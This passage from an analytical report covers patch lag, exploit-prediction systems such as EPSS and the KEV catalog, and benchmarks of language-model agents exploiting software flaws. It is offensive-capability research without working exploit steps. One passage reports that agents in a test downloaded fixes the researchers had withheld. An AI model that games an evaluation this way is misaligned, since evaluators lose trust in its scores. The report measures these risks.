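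The volume of work makes these delays worse. The number of flaw records in the Qualys data rose from 296 million in 2024 to 527 million in 2025. Some organisations fixed dangerous flaws before CISA listed them, which accounted for 63.7 million records in 2025, 30% more than in 2024. But the total grew by 78%, so the share fixed early fell from 16.6% to 12.1%. Patch lag may have grown since AI began adding to the supply of fixes.

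In each of the four years, between 58% and 63% of flaws were still open a week after detection. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports Verizon's suggestion that this could be a first measurement of a "speed of light" for patching, a limit on any process that relies on people to assess and approve each change. Abbasi works for Qualys, which sells automated patching and so benefits from this conclusion. Even without today's AI, Cyentia's best performers were several times faster than the average firm, so the limit probably comes more from common procedures than from human patching itself.

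Slow procedures don't explain why fixing nearly stopped after about nine months. In 2025, the share of flaws still open fell only from 9.7% to 9.0% between day 280 and day 364, even though scanners had found these flaws and CISA had warned that attackers were using them.

### Refrigerators that nobody could patch

Some machines stay vulnerable because their makers no longer issue fixes. On the night of 11 October 2026, attackers took control of refrigeration equipment in French supermarkets and made it defrost continuously, ruining millions of euros' worth of food. *Supermarket Refrigeration Attack Widens to Copeland, Dixell Controllers* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that roughly 700 stores were affected.

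Danfoss, a Danish company that made many of the controllers, said that most of its affected units were either old models that no longer received updates or current ones running outdated software. *Danfoss moves to mitigate cyberattack* (Everitt, 2026) reports that the company declared one of the old models obsolete in 2021 and phased out the other in 2016. Commercial refrigerators can work for decades, so a shop has little reason to replace a controller that still keeps food cold.

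Danfoss released fixes for the current model in March and August 2025. More than a year later, the security company Censys found through scans that 74% of the French control panels visible on the internet still lacked some or all of those fixes (Poireault, 2026, *France*).

Censys counted 1,825 of these panels in France on the day of the attack and 537 three days later, a fall of 71%. Patched and unpatched panels disappeared at about the same rate because owners were taking them off the internet. If owners had been installing the fixes instead, the share of panels with up-to-date software would have grown. Counting only vulnerable panels would have made this look like fast patching. Censys thought disconnecting the panels was probably the best choice, since they had no need to be directly online.

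In other countries the number of visible panels fell much less, from 1,166 to 966. At the start of November, attackers struck more than 100 stores elsewhere in Europe, including some in Belgium, Sweden and Ireland (Kovacs, 2026, *Over 100 European Stores Hit as Supermarket Fridge Attacks Return*). The security researcher Kevin Beaumont said many of the affected units had no patch available. *Second wave of refrigeration cyberattacks hits European supermarkets* (Zorz, 2026) also quotes the head of a Belgian refrigeration company, who said a thorough fix required physical changes to the units as well as a software update.

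The attackers may not have used an unpatched flaw. Vincent Strubel, who heads the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, told the Senate on 21 October that they had not needed a zero-day or the flaws that researchers had recently documented. Le Monde Informatique's *Frigos de supermarchés piratés* reports that he attributed the attacks to weak passwords on controllers that anyone could reach over the internet. Beaumont, however, said the November attacks used the same vulnerability as those in October, and Danfoss had not confirmed how the attackers got in.

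If Strubel is right, these attacks resemble the FortiGate break-ins and are poor evidence that attackers exploit old flaws. They still show how little patching can do for some equipment. The owner of a controller whose maker stopped issuing updates in 2016 can only restrict access to it or replace it. Nobody had publicly identified the attackers by early November, so the case is not evidence about AI agents either.

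### What faster exploits add

Qualys studied 52 exploited flaws and found that for 88% of them, the average organisation took longer to install the fix than attackers took to start using the flaw. But the first attack on a flaw may hit only one victim, and attackers used half of these flaws before anyone had disclosed them, when no organisation could have patched. It would be more useful to measure how much longer machines are at risk when exploits arrive sooner.

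A simplified model gives a first answer. Suppose that owners fix machines at a steady rate, so that the share still open halves every *h* days, and that a working exploit appears *a* days after the fix. The remaining exposure, averaged over all the machines that originally had the flaw, is the area under the survival curve from day *a* onwards:

*E* = (*h* / ln 2) × 2<sup>−*a*/*h*</sup>

The result, in machine-days per machine, is the number of days an average machine spends open to a working exploit. The table first uses Verizon's 43 days as the half-life, then half that figure.

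| Half-life | Exploit appears | Machines still open that day | Remaining exposure per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 days | Day 44 | 49% | 31 machine-days |
| 43 days | Day 4 | 94% | 58 machine-days |
| 21.5 days | Day 4 | 88% | 27 machine-days |

When the exploit appears 40 days earlier, exposure nearly doubles. Patching twice as fast more than offsets the increase. But even with faster patching, 88% of the machines are still unpatched on day 4, so it would do little against an attacker whose agent can attack all of them that day.

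Verizon's median of 43 days only roughly approximates a half-life. It measures the time until an organisation has completely fixed a flaw, rather than fixed half of its machines, which makes it too long. But organisations completely fixed only 26% of the flaws, and the median presumably leaves out most of the rest, which makes it too short.

The steady rate is also unrealistic. With a half-life of 43 days, only 0.3% of machines would still be open after a year, but Qualys found 9%. The 20,000 invented Quillport servers show a similar gap. Half had the fix after 30 days, so at a steady rate only about 48 would still have been vulnerable at the end of the year, but 1,500 were.

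We can replace the steady patching rate with the Qualys curve for 2025 if we treat the day CISA listed a flaw as the day its fix came out. If we join the points in the earlier table and count only the first year, machines are exposed for an average of about 65 days when an exploit appears on day 4 and about 47 days when it appears on day 44. The earlier exploit increases exposure by a little over a third, far less than in the simple model, because so much of the exposure comes from machines that stay unpatched for months in either case.

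More than half of the 65 machine-days fall after day 91, so owners would remove more than half of the exposure if they fixed or disconnected every remaining machine on that day. They would save only about four machine-days if they fixed on day 4 all the machines that they now fix between day 4 and day 28.

That comparison probably undervalues speed, because it treats every day as equally dangerous. Attackers often rush to use a new exploit, as they did with the PHP flaws. They may break into an exposed machine on the first day, and a repair two weeks later won't undo that. Some machines in the long tail may also be hard to reach from the internet.

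On the Qualys curve, owners fix about 45% of machines between day 4 and day 44. An exploit that appears on day 44 threatens only the 31% still unfixed by then, while one that appears on day 4 threatens both groups. Much of the risk that agents add through known flaws therefore falls on organisations that install fixes within a few weeks, which used to be soon enough.

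## Whether exploit prediction still works when exploits are cheap

A typical organisation fixes only about one in ten of its open flaws in a month, so it has to decide which matter most. This has been manageable because attackers ignore most flaws. In 2024, Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, produced with FIRST, an international association of computer emergency teams, found signs that attackers had used about 6% of all published flaws. An organisation that could identify that 6% in advance could leave most of its other patching for later.

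If agents can write an exploit for a few dollars, attackers may start using flaws from the other 94%, and a method trained on attackers' past choices may direct defenders to the wrong machines.

### What the 6% figure leaves out

The 6% figure covers only flaws that somebody saw attackers use. Many sightings come from sensors that recognise an attack by its known pattern, so they miss attacks that nobody has described and attacks on networks without a sensor. Cyentia found that half of the exploited flaws never turned up in more than one in 5,000 organisations. Researchers who watched only a few thousand organisations would have missed many of these, so the true share is probably above 6%. Sensors can also inflate the figure, because they may record failed attempts.

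The percentage also mixes flaws of very different ages. Attackers have had more than a decade to exploit a flaw from 2010 but only a few months to exploit one published just before the count. Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* gives a similar share of about 5%, but that number comes from EPSS, the system that Cyentia's study was evaluating, so it is not independent confirmation.

### Severity scores, attack records and forecasts

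The oldest of the common ways to rank flaws is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. An assessor records whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether the attack needs a password or a mistake by a user, and how much damage it could do. A formula turns these answers into a score. The basic score doesn't account for whether attackers are interested in the flaw.

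CISA's KEV catalog, which began in 2021 and had 1,484 entries at the end of 2025, lists flaws that attackers have already exploited. CISA adds a flaw only when it has clear evidence of exploitation and can tell owners what to do about it. Almost everything in the catalog is therefore worth fixing, but a flaw usually appears there after its first victims have been attacked, and many exploited flaws never appear. Garrity reports that VulnCheck saw attackers try 61 newly exploited flaws on its decoy machines in the first half of 2026, and CISA had listed only 12 of them.

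Every day, EPSS estimates the probability that attackers will exploit each published flaw in the next 30 days. Its developers train a machine-learning model on records of past flaws and data on which ones attackers exploited, so the model learns which features tend to come before exploitation. If the probabilities are accurate, attackers will exploit about five of every 100 flaws with a score of 0.05 within 30 days.

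EPSS's inputs include the software's maker, the flaw's age, words in its description, its CVSS details, online mentions and any public exploit code, according to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025). EPSS does not account for how much harm an attack would do or what other defences a company has, so a test server and a hospital's main database get the same score if they share a flaw.

Efficiency and coverage measure how well a patching rule works. Efficiency is the share of flagged flaws that attackers exploit, and coverage is the share of exploited flaws that the rule flags. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* uses attack data on roughly 12,000 flaws a month to compare two rules with about the same coverage.

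| Rule | Share of all flaws to fix | Efficiency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or higher | 50.7% | 6% | 74.6% |
| EPSS version 4 | 6% | 47% | About the same |

By this comparison, a company could get roughly the same protection for about an eighth of the work. EPSS version 5 replaced version 4 on 15 June 2026 and covers more than 318,000 flaws. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that version 5 scored 0.633 on a measure of how well it ranks exploited flaws above the rest, while version 4 scored 0.514 on the same data. Guessing would score about 0.025, and a perfect model would score 1.

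Empirical Security helps build EPSS and sells services based on it. Outsiders cannot fully check these results, and a member of the group that oversees EPSS complains on a CERT/CC site that most of the group's members cannot see the code or the data.

### Combining the tools

Shimizu and Hashimoto (2025), in *Vulnerability Management Chaining*, tested a rule that uses all three tools. It selects flaws that are in the KEV catalog or have an EPSS score of at least 0.088, then drops those with a CVSS score below 7. They applied it to 28,377 flaws published between April 2022 and April 2023. Security companies had publicly reported attacks on 90 of these.

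The combined rule cut urgent work by about 95% compared with the severity rule of fixing everything rated 7 or higher. It still covered 85.6% of the exploited flaws, compared with 90% for the severity rule. The efficiency figures imply that the combined rule flagged about 850 flaws and the severity rule about 16,000.

The same results suggest that the KEV catalog accounted for nearly all of the combined rule's coverage. Alone, it covered 86.7% of the exploited flaws (78 of 90), slightly more than the combined rule. It flagged only about 105 flaws to do so, an efficiency of 74.3% compared with the combined rule's 9.1%. EPSS added seven exploited flaws that were not in the catalog, but the severity filter then removed eight.

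The study also favored the catalog, because Shimizu and Hashimoto used the version from 30 April 2023, the last day of the period. By then, CISA had had time to add flaws that attackers had used. A company making decisions in 2022 would not have had that list. The EPSS scores came from the same day, so the study measures how well the tools described attacks that had mostly happened already.

Its choice of exploited flaws matters even more. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), the paper behind version 3 of EPSS, used a much wider set, drawn from 6.4 million observed exploit attempts. The KEV catalog covered only 5.9% of the exploited flaws in that set, while EPSS covered 82%. Security companies tend to write about the attacks that CISA also notices, while sensors pick up thousands of less prominent ones. The catalog therefore seems to cover prominent attacks well and the rest poorly.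 If exploits become easy to produce, there could be many attacks of the less prominent kind.

### Estimating attacks that nobody recorded

The US standards agency NIST has proposed a way to estimate how many exploited flaws are missing from such lists. Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, call their measure LEV. It looks backwards, using a flaw's past EPSS scores to estimate the chance that attackers have already used it. In simplified form, if the scores for successive 30-day periods were *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>n</sub>, the estimate is

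LEV = 1 − (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − *p*<sub>n</sub>).

A flaw that scored 0.05 in each of 12 months would have a 46% chance of having been exploited, even though it never looked urgent in any one month. Adding up these probabilities for all flaws gives an expected number of exploited flaws, which can be compared with the number listed in the KEV catalog.

The LEV calculation treats each month as an independent chance for a flaw to be exploited. If EPSS overrates a flaw because it doesn't account for the faulty feature being almost always switched off, the error recurs every month and LEV compounds it. According to the proposal's abstract, EPSS has "known inaccurate values" and measuring LEV's performance will require help from industry. LEV also cannot reflect a change in attackers' habits until EPSS does.

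### Useless flaws or busy attackers

Whether agents will make these forecasts unreliable depends on why attackers left most flaws alone. Timothée Chauvin, a researcher who has built a benchmark for finding flaws with language models, argues that attackers lacked the time. If he is right, the 6% figure reflects a shortage of skilled labour that agents are now relieving. If instead most flaws were of no use to attackers, cheaper labour will not lead attackers to exploit them.

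A calculation shows how both could be true of different flaws. An exploit is worth building if *N* × *v* exceeds *F*, where *N* is the number of vulnerable machines an attacker can reach, *v* is the expected profit from each and *F* is the cost of building the exploit. Suppose 50 hotels run a booking program with a flaw, and an attacker could expect to make $100 from each, or $5,000 in total. Paying a specialist $10,000 to write the exploit would lose the attacker money, so the flaw would go unused, but an agent that could write it for $200 would make the attack profitable.

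Now suppose a second flaw in the program works only for someone who already has the administrator's password. That person can already do everything the exploit would allow, so *v* is zero and the flaw isn't worth exploiting, however little the exploit costs. Chauvin's argument holds only if a large share of unused flaws are like the first one.

The scarcity of exploits offers some support for this. Tenable's *Cyber risk lurks in the vulnerability disclosure gaps* found public exploit code for only 2.6% of 63,862 flaws published between January 2024 and September 2025. Nobody may have put in the work for most of the others. But researchers also have little reason to write code for a flaw that achieves nothing, so the figure isn't conclusive. Cyentia's finding that half of exploited flaws were so rarely seen is somewhat better evidence for Chauvin's view, because it shows that attackers sometimes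 exploit flaws that offer few victims.

Attackers may also leave a usable flaw alone because they don't need it. Researchers at Cisco's Talos threat intelligence unit argue that attackers need only enough working flaws to reach their targets, and that they use the same ones against many organisations (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). An attacker who can already enter a company through its firewall gains little from a second way in through its printers. This would still be true of existing targets if exploits were easier to develop, but attackers might use more flaws if they moved on to small businesses with unusual software, where the old exploits don't work.

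Events in 2026 are consistent with both explanations. Talos found that the number of published flaws had risen 105% in a year, while additions to the KEV catalog had risen 37%. Microsoft's October release contained 1,415 flaws, and attackers were known to have used one of them by then. Exploitation may have lagged because most of the new flaws are useless, but Chauvin's explanation also predicts a lag, since attackers who are short of time don't get more of it when researchers publish more flaws.

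Old flaws provide a better test, because if agents have given attackers more time, some of it should go into the huge stock of flaws that nobody has used. VulnCheck's data shows no sign of this up to June. It recorded 148 flaws whose first known exploitation came more than a year after publication, a slightly slower rate than in 2025, when it recorded 320 over the whole year. This counts against a strong version of Chauvin's argument, but not decisively, because attackers with new agents would sensibly start with the latest fixes, which few owners have installed. The automated system that Google described in November did this.

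### How a good rule could fail

Suppose there are 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 60 of them. A patching rule flags 100 flaws, including 48 of the 60, so its efficiency is 48% and its coverage is 80%. Attackers then acquire agents and exploit another 60 flaws. The effect on the rule's efficiency and coverage depends on which flaws they choose.

| Extra flaws that attackers use | Exploited flaws the rule catches | Efficiency | Coverage |
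|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 of 60 | 48% | 80% |
| 60 drawn evenly from the 940 unused ones | About 51 of 120 | 51% | 43% |
| 60, half of them already flagged | 78 of 120 | 78% | 65% |

If attackers were equally likely to pick any of the 940 unused flaws, coverage would fall by almost half, because only 52 of those flaws are on the list and attackers would pick only about three of them. Efficiency would rise slightly, so a security team that judged its rule by how often its urgent repairs proved justified would think the rule was working better than before.

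An even draw is a pessimistic assumption, close to the worst possible case, since coverage would still be 40% if none of the new flaws were on the list. It would also mean that attackers were as interested in a flaw that needs an administrator's password as in one that any stranger can use over the internet. Agents make exploits cheaper to develop, but they don't make worthless access valuable, so many of the features that attract people to a flaw, such as easy access and wide use of the affected software, should still matter to an attacker with agents.

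Google's figures for 2026 also suggest that attackers favor some flaws over others. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the flaws Google rates as high risk made up only about 3% of those disclosed, but 53% of those Google recorded attackers using between January and August, up from 22% in 2025. Exploitation therefore became more concentrated in high-risk flaws as agents improved. However, Google may raise a flaw's rating after seeing an attack, which would make the ratings look better at prediction than they are.

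### What retraining can repair

A model that learned from human attackers can also learn from attackers who use agents. If agents prove especially good at exploiting flaws in website plugins, sensors will record the attacks and the developers will retrain EPSS on the new data. Plugin flaws will then get higher scores, so the list of 100 flaws will contain more of them and fewer flaws of kinds that attackers have abandoned.

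If attackers really drew evenly from the unused flaws, retraining would raise the model's estimate of how common exploitation is, but it wouldn't help identify which flaws to move up the list, because there would be no pattern to find. To get coverage back to 80%, the organisation in the example would have to catch 96 of the 120 exploited flaws. Its list of 100 catches about 51. If it chose the rest at random, it would have to flag about 690 of its 1,000 flaws in total. Prediction would then save less than a third of the work, and automatic updates might make more sense than a careful ranking.

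Retraining also takes time. EPSS updates its scores daily, but the model behind them changes only with a new version. Version 3 came out in March 2023, version 4 in March 2025 and version 5 in June 2026. Empirical Security says that version 3's accuracy declined only slightly in two years, which suggests that attackers' habits used to change slowly, though they may change faster with agents. Each new version can also disrupt rules based on the old scores. Empirical Security's *EPSS* notes that the amount of work implied by a given score shifted in version 4, so a company that kept its old threshold would have had a longer or shorter list of flaws to fix.

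Daily updates can still be too slow for a fast attack. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) describes a flaw published on 19 December 2025 whose EPSS score was 0.035 after a week and 0.638 after 30 days. CISA added it to the KEV catalog in March, so a company that acted on the 30-day score would have acted before the listing. But an agent can exploit some flaws on the day the fix is released, when the EPSS model has little more than a description as input.

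If exploits are easy to produce, one of the model's inputs may also become less useful. Public exploit code has been a useful warning because someone had to think a flaw was worth the effort of writing it. Language models can now produce exploit code, or something that looks like it, for any flaw in the news. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's researchers had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August, compared with just over 20,000 in all of 2025. Fake exploits were common for prominent flaws, and the researchers most often rejected entries because they contained no exploit. Version 5 of EPSS filters this material better. But if working code soon exists for almost every flaw, its presence will no longer help distinguish between them, however good the filter is.

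### What changed in 2026

The share of published flaws that attackers use appears to have fallen. Garrity finds that the ratio of newly exploited flaws to newly published ones fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026, measured by half-year. These percentages cannot be compared with Cyentia's 6%, which covers exploitation at any time in a flaw's life. The security company Rapid7 (2026) found that the number of newly published flaws with high or critical severity doubled from a year earlier to 8,539 in the second quarter, while the number of newly exploited flaws stayed at around 40.

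The share of published flaws that are exploited has fallen mainly because more flaws are being published, so the fall does not mean less danger. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the year's total had reached six figures by mid-November. AI discovery is one cause. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds that organisations were clearing backlogs and that more open-source projects were reporting their flaws. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks both published and exploited flaws, does not calculate the share, partly because more organisations can now issue CVE identifiers. The share is also lower because many of the newest flaws have had little time to be exploited. The number of exploited flaws, which matters more to a potential victim, rose in Google's, VulnCheck's and CISA's data.

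There is less evidence on whether EPSS has become less accurate. The best test so far is by Martinuz and Ceravolo, who avoided hindsight by reconstructing each flaw's scores as they stood 30 days after publication. They left out flaws already in the KEV catalog, chose the top 5% by each score and counted how many CISA added to the catalog in the following 180 days.

| Flaws published | Later listed by CISA | Caught by EPSS | Caught by CVSS |
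|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to 31 December 2025 | 40 | 16 | 5 |
| January to March 2026 | 11 | 3 | 4 |

For 2025, EPSS did much better than CVSS and caught eight times as many flaws as random picking would have, but it still missed 60% of the flaws that CISA later added to KEV. Doubling the list from 5% to 10% of all flaws would have caught only four more. EPSS's 40% coverage is far below what Empirical Security reports, partly because this test includes only new flaws that CISA had not yet listed, and counts only KEV listings, not every attack that a sensor records.

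EPSS's coverage fell from 40% to 27% in the 2026 result, but 11 flaws are too few to show a decline. If EPSS still caught 40% on average, it would catch three or fewer of 11 about 30% of the time. The CVSS result is even less reliable, because so many flaws scored 9.8 that publication order decided most of the list. CVSS could have caught anywhere from one to five flaws if the ties had been broken differently.

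Both periods used version 4 of EPSS and ended before disclosures rose sharply over the summer, so they can't show how version 5 performs against attackers with the agents that Google and the NCSC described in November. Empirical Security's comparison shows that version 5 is better than version 4, but not whether version 4 had got worse since its release. In a summary of its recent research, the company says that disclosures more than tripled in 2026 without a matching rise in exploited flaws, and that the exploited ones are easier to spot than the total suggests. This fits Google's figures, though Empirical Security sells predictions.

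EPSS cannot score a flaw until its CVE record is published. Of the flaws VulnCheck listed as newly exploited, attackers had used 23% by the day their CVE records were published. On 5 October, Empirical Security found at least 1,983 public flaws that still had no CVE record, some of which had an exploit available.

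## What controlled tests of agents show

The description in a CVE record helps attackers because it tells them what kind of mistake to look for and often roughly where. Researchers can't tell from records of past attacks how much this helps an agent, but they can measure it by having the agent attack a private copy of vulnerable software with and without the description. If agents rarely succeed without it, flaws become dangerous mainly once they are public, which supports the view that known flaws account for most of the risk. If agents do nearly as well without it, they can also exploit flaws that have no fix.

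### GPT-4 with and without a description

In 2024, Richard Fang and three colleagues collected 15 published flaws in open-source software, most of them in websites and web tools. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* describes their agent as 91 lines of code that let OpenAI's GPT-4 use a browser, a command line and web search. The agent had five tries at each flaw, and the researchers checked by hand whether each attack had worked. It exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) when given their CVE descriptions, but only one (7%) without them. Nine other models exploited none, even with the descriptions.

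The researchers concluded that GPT-4 was much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them. But their other figures suggest that finding the flaw was only part of the difficulty. Without descriptions, GPT-4 correctly identified five of the 15 flaws but exploited only one of them. It would have exploited four at the success rate it had with descriptions. The 13-fold gap therefore reflects both a threefold drop in the number of flaws it identified and a more than fourfold drop in the share of those it exploited. The agent took about as many steps without the description (21 on average) as with it (24), although it had much more to explore. The researchers thought that better planning would help.

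*Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* tested a team of agents on 14 web flaws, all published after GPT-4's training data ended. One agent explored the website and made a plan, a second assigned the work, and specialists each looked for one type of flaw, using reading material about it. The paper reports that the team exploited 42% of the flaws in five tries without descriptions of them, twice the rate of a single agent. A single agent given descriptions succeeded at 1.8 times the team's rate. That works out to about three of the 14 flaws for the single agent without descriptions, six for the team and 11 for the single agent with descriptions.

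The gap between six and 11 looks small partly because the team, which scored six, was a better system than the single agent that had the descriptions. That single agent scored 11 with descriptions and three without them. Organising GPT-4 agents as a team doubled their success against undescribed flaws without any change to the model, so a low score in a test like this may reflect a poorly organised agent.

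The agents in the team also worked from outside, as a visitor to the website would. They missed one flaw because its address did not appear anywhere on the site. An attacker targeting open-source software can read its code, which makes such flaws easier to find.

### The same comparison on more flaws

In a test with only 14 or 15 flaws, one lucky attempt can change the result a lot. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) used 40 flaws in open-source web applications, nearly all published within six weeks in 2024 and all rated critical. An agent succeeded if it achieved any of eight outcomes, such as reading protected files, changing the database or logging in as the administrator. The agent received the public description of the flaw in one version of the test and only the task in the other.

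Given descriptions of the flaws, the best agents exploited 13% of them in five tries. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a later study that used the same benchmark, reports that agents given five tries exploited five flaws (12.5%) with the descriptions and four (10%) without them. With a single try, agents did slightly better without the descriptions (8%) than with them (7%). Either these agents failed so often that knowing where to look hardly mattered, or the test was too small to detect the benefit.

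The original CVE-Bench also had scoring faults, which its developers corrected in a second version. By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex had scored 90% on 34 of the 40 tasks in the original version. Agents have clearly improved a lot on this kind of target, but a single score doesn't show how much a description of the flaw still helps them.

The largest test of this kind, *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), measures whether agents can crash programs, not whether they can break into websites. It uses 1,507 old flaws from 188 open-source projects, all of them memory-handling errors found by OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service. The agent receives the program's source code and has to produce an input that crashes the vulnerable version but not the repaired one.

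CyberGym tests whether agents can reproduce software flaws at four levels of difficulty. At the hardest, the agent receives only the code. The next level adds a short description, typically 24 words long, the third adds a record of where the program crashed, and the easiest adds the fix. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the flaws from the code alone and about 9.4% with the description. GPT-5 had the original study's best result with descriptions, reproducing 22% of a sample of 300 flaws. Claude Mythos Preview reached 83.1% in April 2026.

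The table gathers the tests that used the same flaws in both conditions. The percentages in the second row come from the ratios above.

| Test | Flaws | With description | Without description | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GPT-4 agent, first test | 15 | 87% | 7% | 13 |
| One GPT-4 agent, follow-up | 14 | About 79% | About 21% | 3.7 |
| CVE-Bench, best agents | 40 | 12.5% | 10% | 1.3 |
| CyberGym, GPT-4.1 | 1,507 | 9.4% | 3.5% | 2.7 |

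### Whether the gap has narrowed

The ratios in the table don't establish a trend, even though they are lower in the later tests. The first two rows both describe a single agent built on GPT-4, and the ratio fell from 13 to 3.7 mainly because the researchers chose different flaws. If the agent in the first test had exploited one more flaw without being given a description of it, the ratio would have been 6.5. CyberGym counts a crash as a success, while the other tests require a working attack.

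A better approach is to compare two models on the same pair of tasks. Besides testing agents on old flaws, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 search the latest versions of 431 open-source projects without being told of any flaw. GPT-4.1 found seven previously unknown flaws and GPT-5 found 22, about three times as many. On described flaws, GPT-5's success rate was about 2.3 times GPT-4.1's. The counts are small, but GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4.1 seems at least as large for finding unknown flaws as for reproducing known ones. Mythos Preview's discoveries in real software also suggest this, though nobody knows how many flaws it missed.

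Three benchmarks from 2026 use much harder software than the early tests did, including V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 90 minutes to trigger each of 344 flaws in V8, its Firefox counterpart SpiderMonkey and the core of the Linux operating system. The agents were given the type of flaw, the source files to search and the sort of error to expect, but no description of the mistake. The task was therefore somewhere between triggering a known flaw and finding an unknown one.

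The other two studies examine what happens after an attacker knows about a flaw. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 898 flaws, each with a description and an input that triggered it, and two hours to turn each flaw into a working exploit. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gave agents 41 flaws in V8 along with the fixes, and recorded how far each agent got towards taking control.

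| Benchmark | What the agent receives | What counts as success | Best model and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench Pro | Type of flaw, files to search, expected error | Triggering the flaw | GPT-5.5, 58% |
| ExploitGym | Description and an input that triggers the flaw | Running the agent's own code on the target | Mythos Preview, 17% |
| ExploitBench | Description and fix | Running the agent's own code, with V8's defences on | Mythos Preview, 44% |

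None of these three tests tried the same flaws with and without a description. The closest available comparison is between GPT-5.5's results on V8 in two of them, since it used OpenAI's Codex program both times. It triggered 48% of the V8 flaws in SEC-bench Pro, where it was given only the type of flaw and the files to search, and 76% in ExploitBench, where it was given the fix. The second rate is 1.6 times the first, a much smaller ratio than the early ones for GPT-4.

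However, ExploitBench and SEC-bench Pro used different V8 flaws. ExploitBench also gave agents three tries, and many of the fixes came with a test that partly triggered the flaw, so the ExploitBench score may overstate how much a description helps. But agents in SEC-bench Pro knew which files to search, which makes the gap between the scores look smaller than it would be for a flaw nobody knew about.

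Comparing less similar tests can give absurd results. In *Patch-to-PoC*, a 2026 study cited by Lee and Brumley, agents that were given the fixes triggered crashes for 56% of the Linux flaws tested. GPT-5.5 triggered 77% of the Linux flaws in SEC-bench Pro without seeing the fixes. The studies used different models and flaws, and probably judged success differently, so the lower rate in *Patch-to-PoC* doesn't show that seeing a fix makes the task harder. Nie and colleagues reviewed research on security agents and also found that assessment methods were often impossible to compare.

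The gap has probably narrowed since 2024, but by an unknown amount. The tested models date from April 2026 or earlier. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra would probably do better with or without a description of the flaw. Its attack on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network can't be used to measure the gap, because the institute had not planted a flaw there.

### Old flaws standing in for unknown ones

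Except in the search of 431 current projects, the "unknown" flaws in these tests were old ones whose descriptions the researchers had withheld. Lee and colleagues report that *ZeroDayBench*, a 2026 benchmark that aims to test agents on unseen flaws, also draws on real CVE entries. Researchers need a flaw they already understand to check whether an agent has found it, but this makes the test different from a real search.

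A model's training data may include information about the flaw being tested. This matters most when the model isn't given a description, because it could draw on that information instead. The gap between results with and without descriptions would then look smaller than it is. To check for this, researchers compare results on flaws published before and after the model's training data ends. In the first test, GPT-4 with descriptions exploited all four flaws published before that date and nine of the 11 published after it.

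In CyberGym, none of four models did significantly worse on later flaws than on earlier ones. With descriptions, GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.7% of the earlier flaws and eight of the 142 later ones (5.6%), a difference that could be due to chance because the later group was so small. Without descriptions, where memory should help most, it reproduced five of the 142 (3.5%), the same as its rate for the whole collection. This is fairly good evidence that memory did not inflate GPT-4.1's score on undescribed flaws. Among the later flaws, it reproduced only three more with descriptions than without.

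Agents with internet access can look up the answer. Lee and colleagues found that agents in an early version of their test had downloaded the fixes that the researchers were withholding. GPT-5.5 solved 122 of the 137 Linux tasks with internet access, and 106 in the final version, which had no internet access and stricter rules on what the attacker could do. The GPT-4 agent in the first test of 2024 could also search the web. In the follow-up, the researchers checked that the agents had not searched for the flaws.

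Tests on old flaws give an agent an advantage even if it doesn't remember the flaw or look it up, because the software is certain to contain a flaw that can be found. An automated tool was able to find every flaw in CyberGym. In the latest versions of the 431 projects, which contained 1,748 programs, GPT-4.1 produced 16 crashes, fewer than one for every 100 programs, even though any crash counted. In the test on old flaws, where it had to trigger one particular flaw, it succeeded 3.5% of the time. Scores on old flaws therefore probably overstate how often an agent will find a flaw in software that its developers keep testing and repairing.

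Most of these tests are also biased in the opposite direction, because they give credit only for using the flaw the researchers chose, while an attacker can use any flaw that works. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview ran its own code on 226 targets, but on 69 of them it used a different flaw from the one it had been given. GPT-5.5 did the same on 90 of 210. More than a third of the two models' combined break-ins therefore did not count towards their scores.

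Wang and colleagues read through some of these cases. Usually the agent found a more useful flaw nearby while studying the one it was given. Less often, it decided that the given flaw was useless and searched the program for another. Because the software was out of date, some of the alternatives may have been published flaws from the model's training data, so the 159 cases are not a count of zero-days. They show that an agent can start with a known flaw and finish with another that nobody pointed out to it. This gives some support to the view that the distinction between known and unknown flaws matters less than it did.

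Agents in two of the benchmarks also found unknown flaws by accident. In SEC-bench Pro, agents looking for old flaws in V8 found two new ones, and Google paid a $20,000 bounty for one. In CyberGym, agents produced 759 inputs that still crashed a program after the target flaw had been fixed. The researchers checked these inputs against the latest versions of the programs and identified nine new flaws. Attackers who use agents to turn published fixes into exploits may also find new flaws this way, without reporting them.

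### From a crash to a working attack

CyberGym and SEC-bench Pro stop when the agent triggers the flaw, which often just crashes the program. Lee and Brumley measured how much work remains after that. They divided an attack on V8 into 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running a program of the attacker's choice, and had the software itself check each one.

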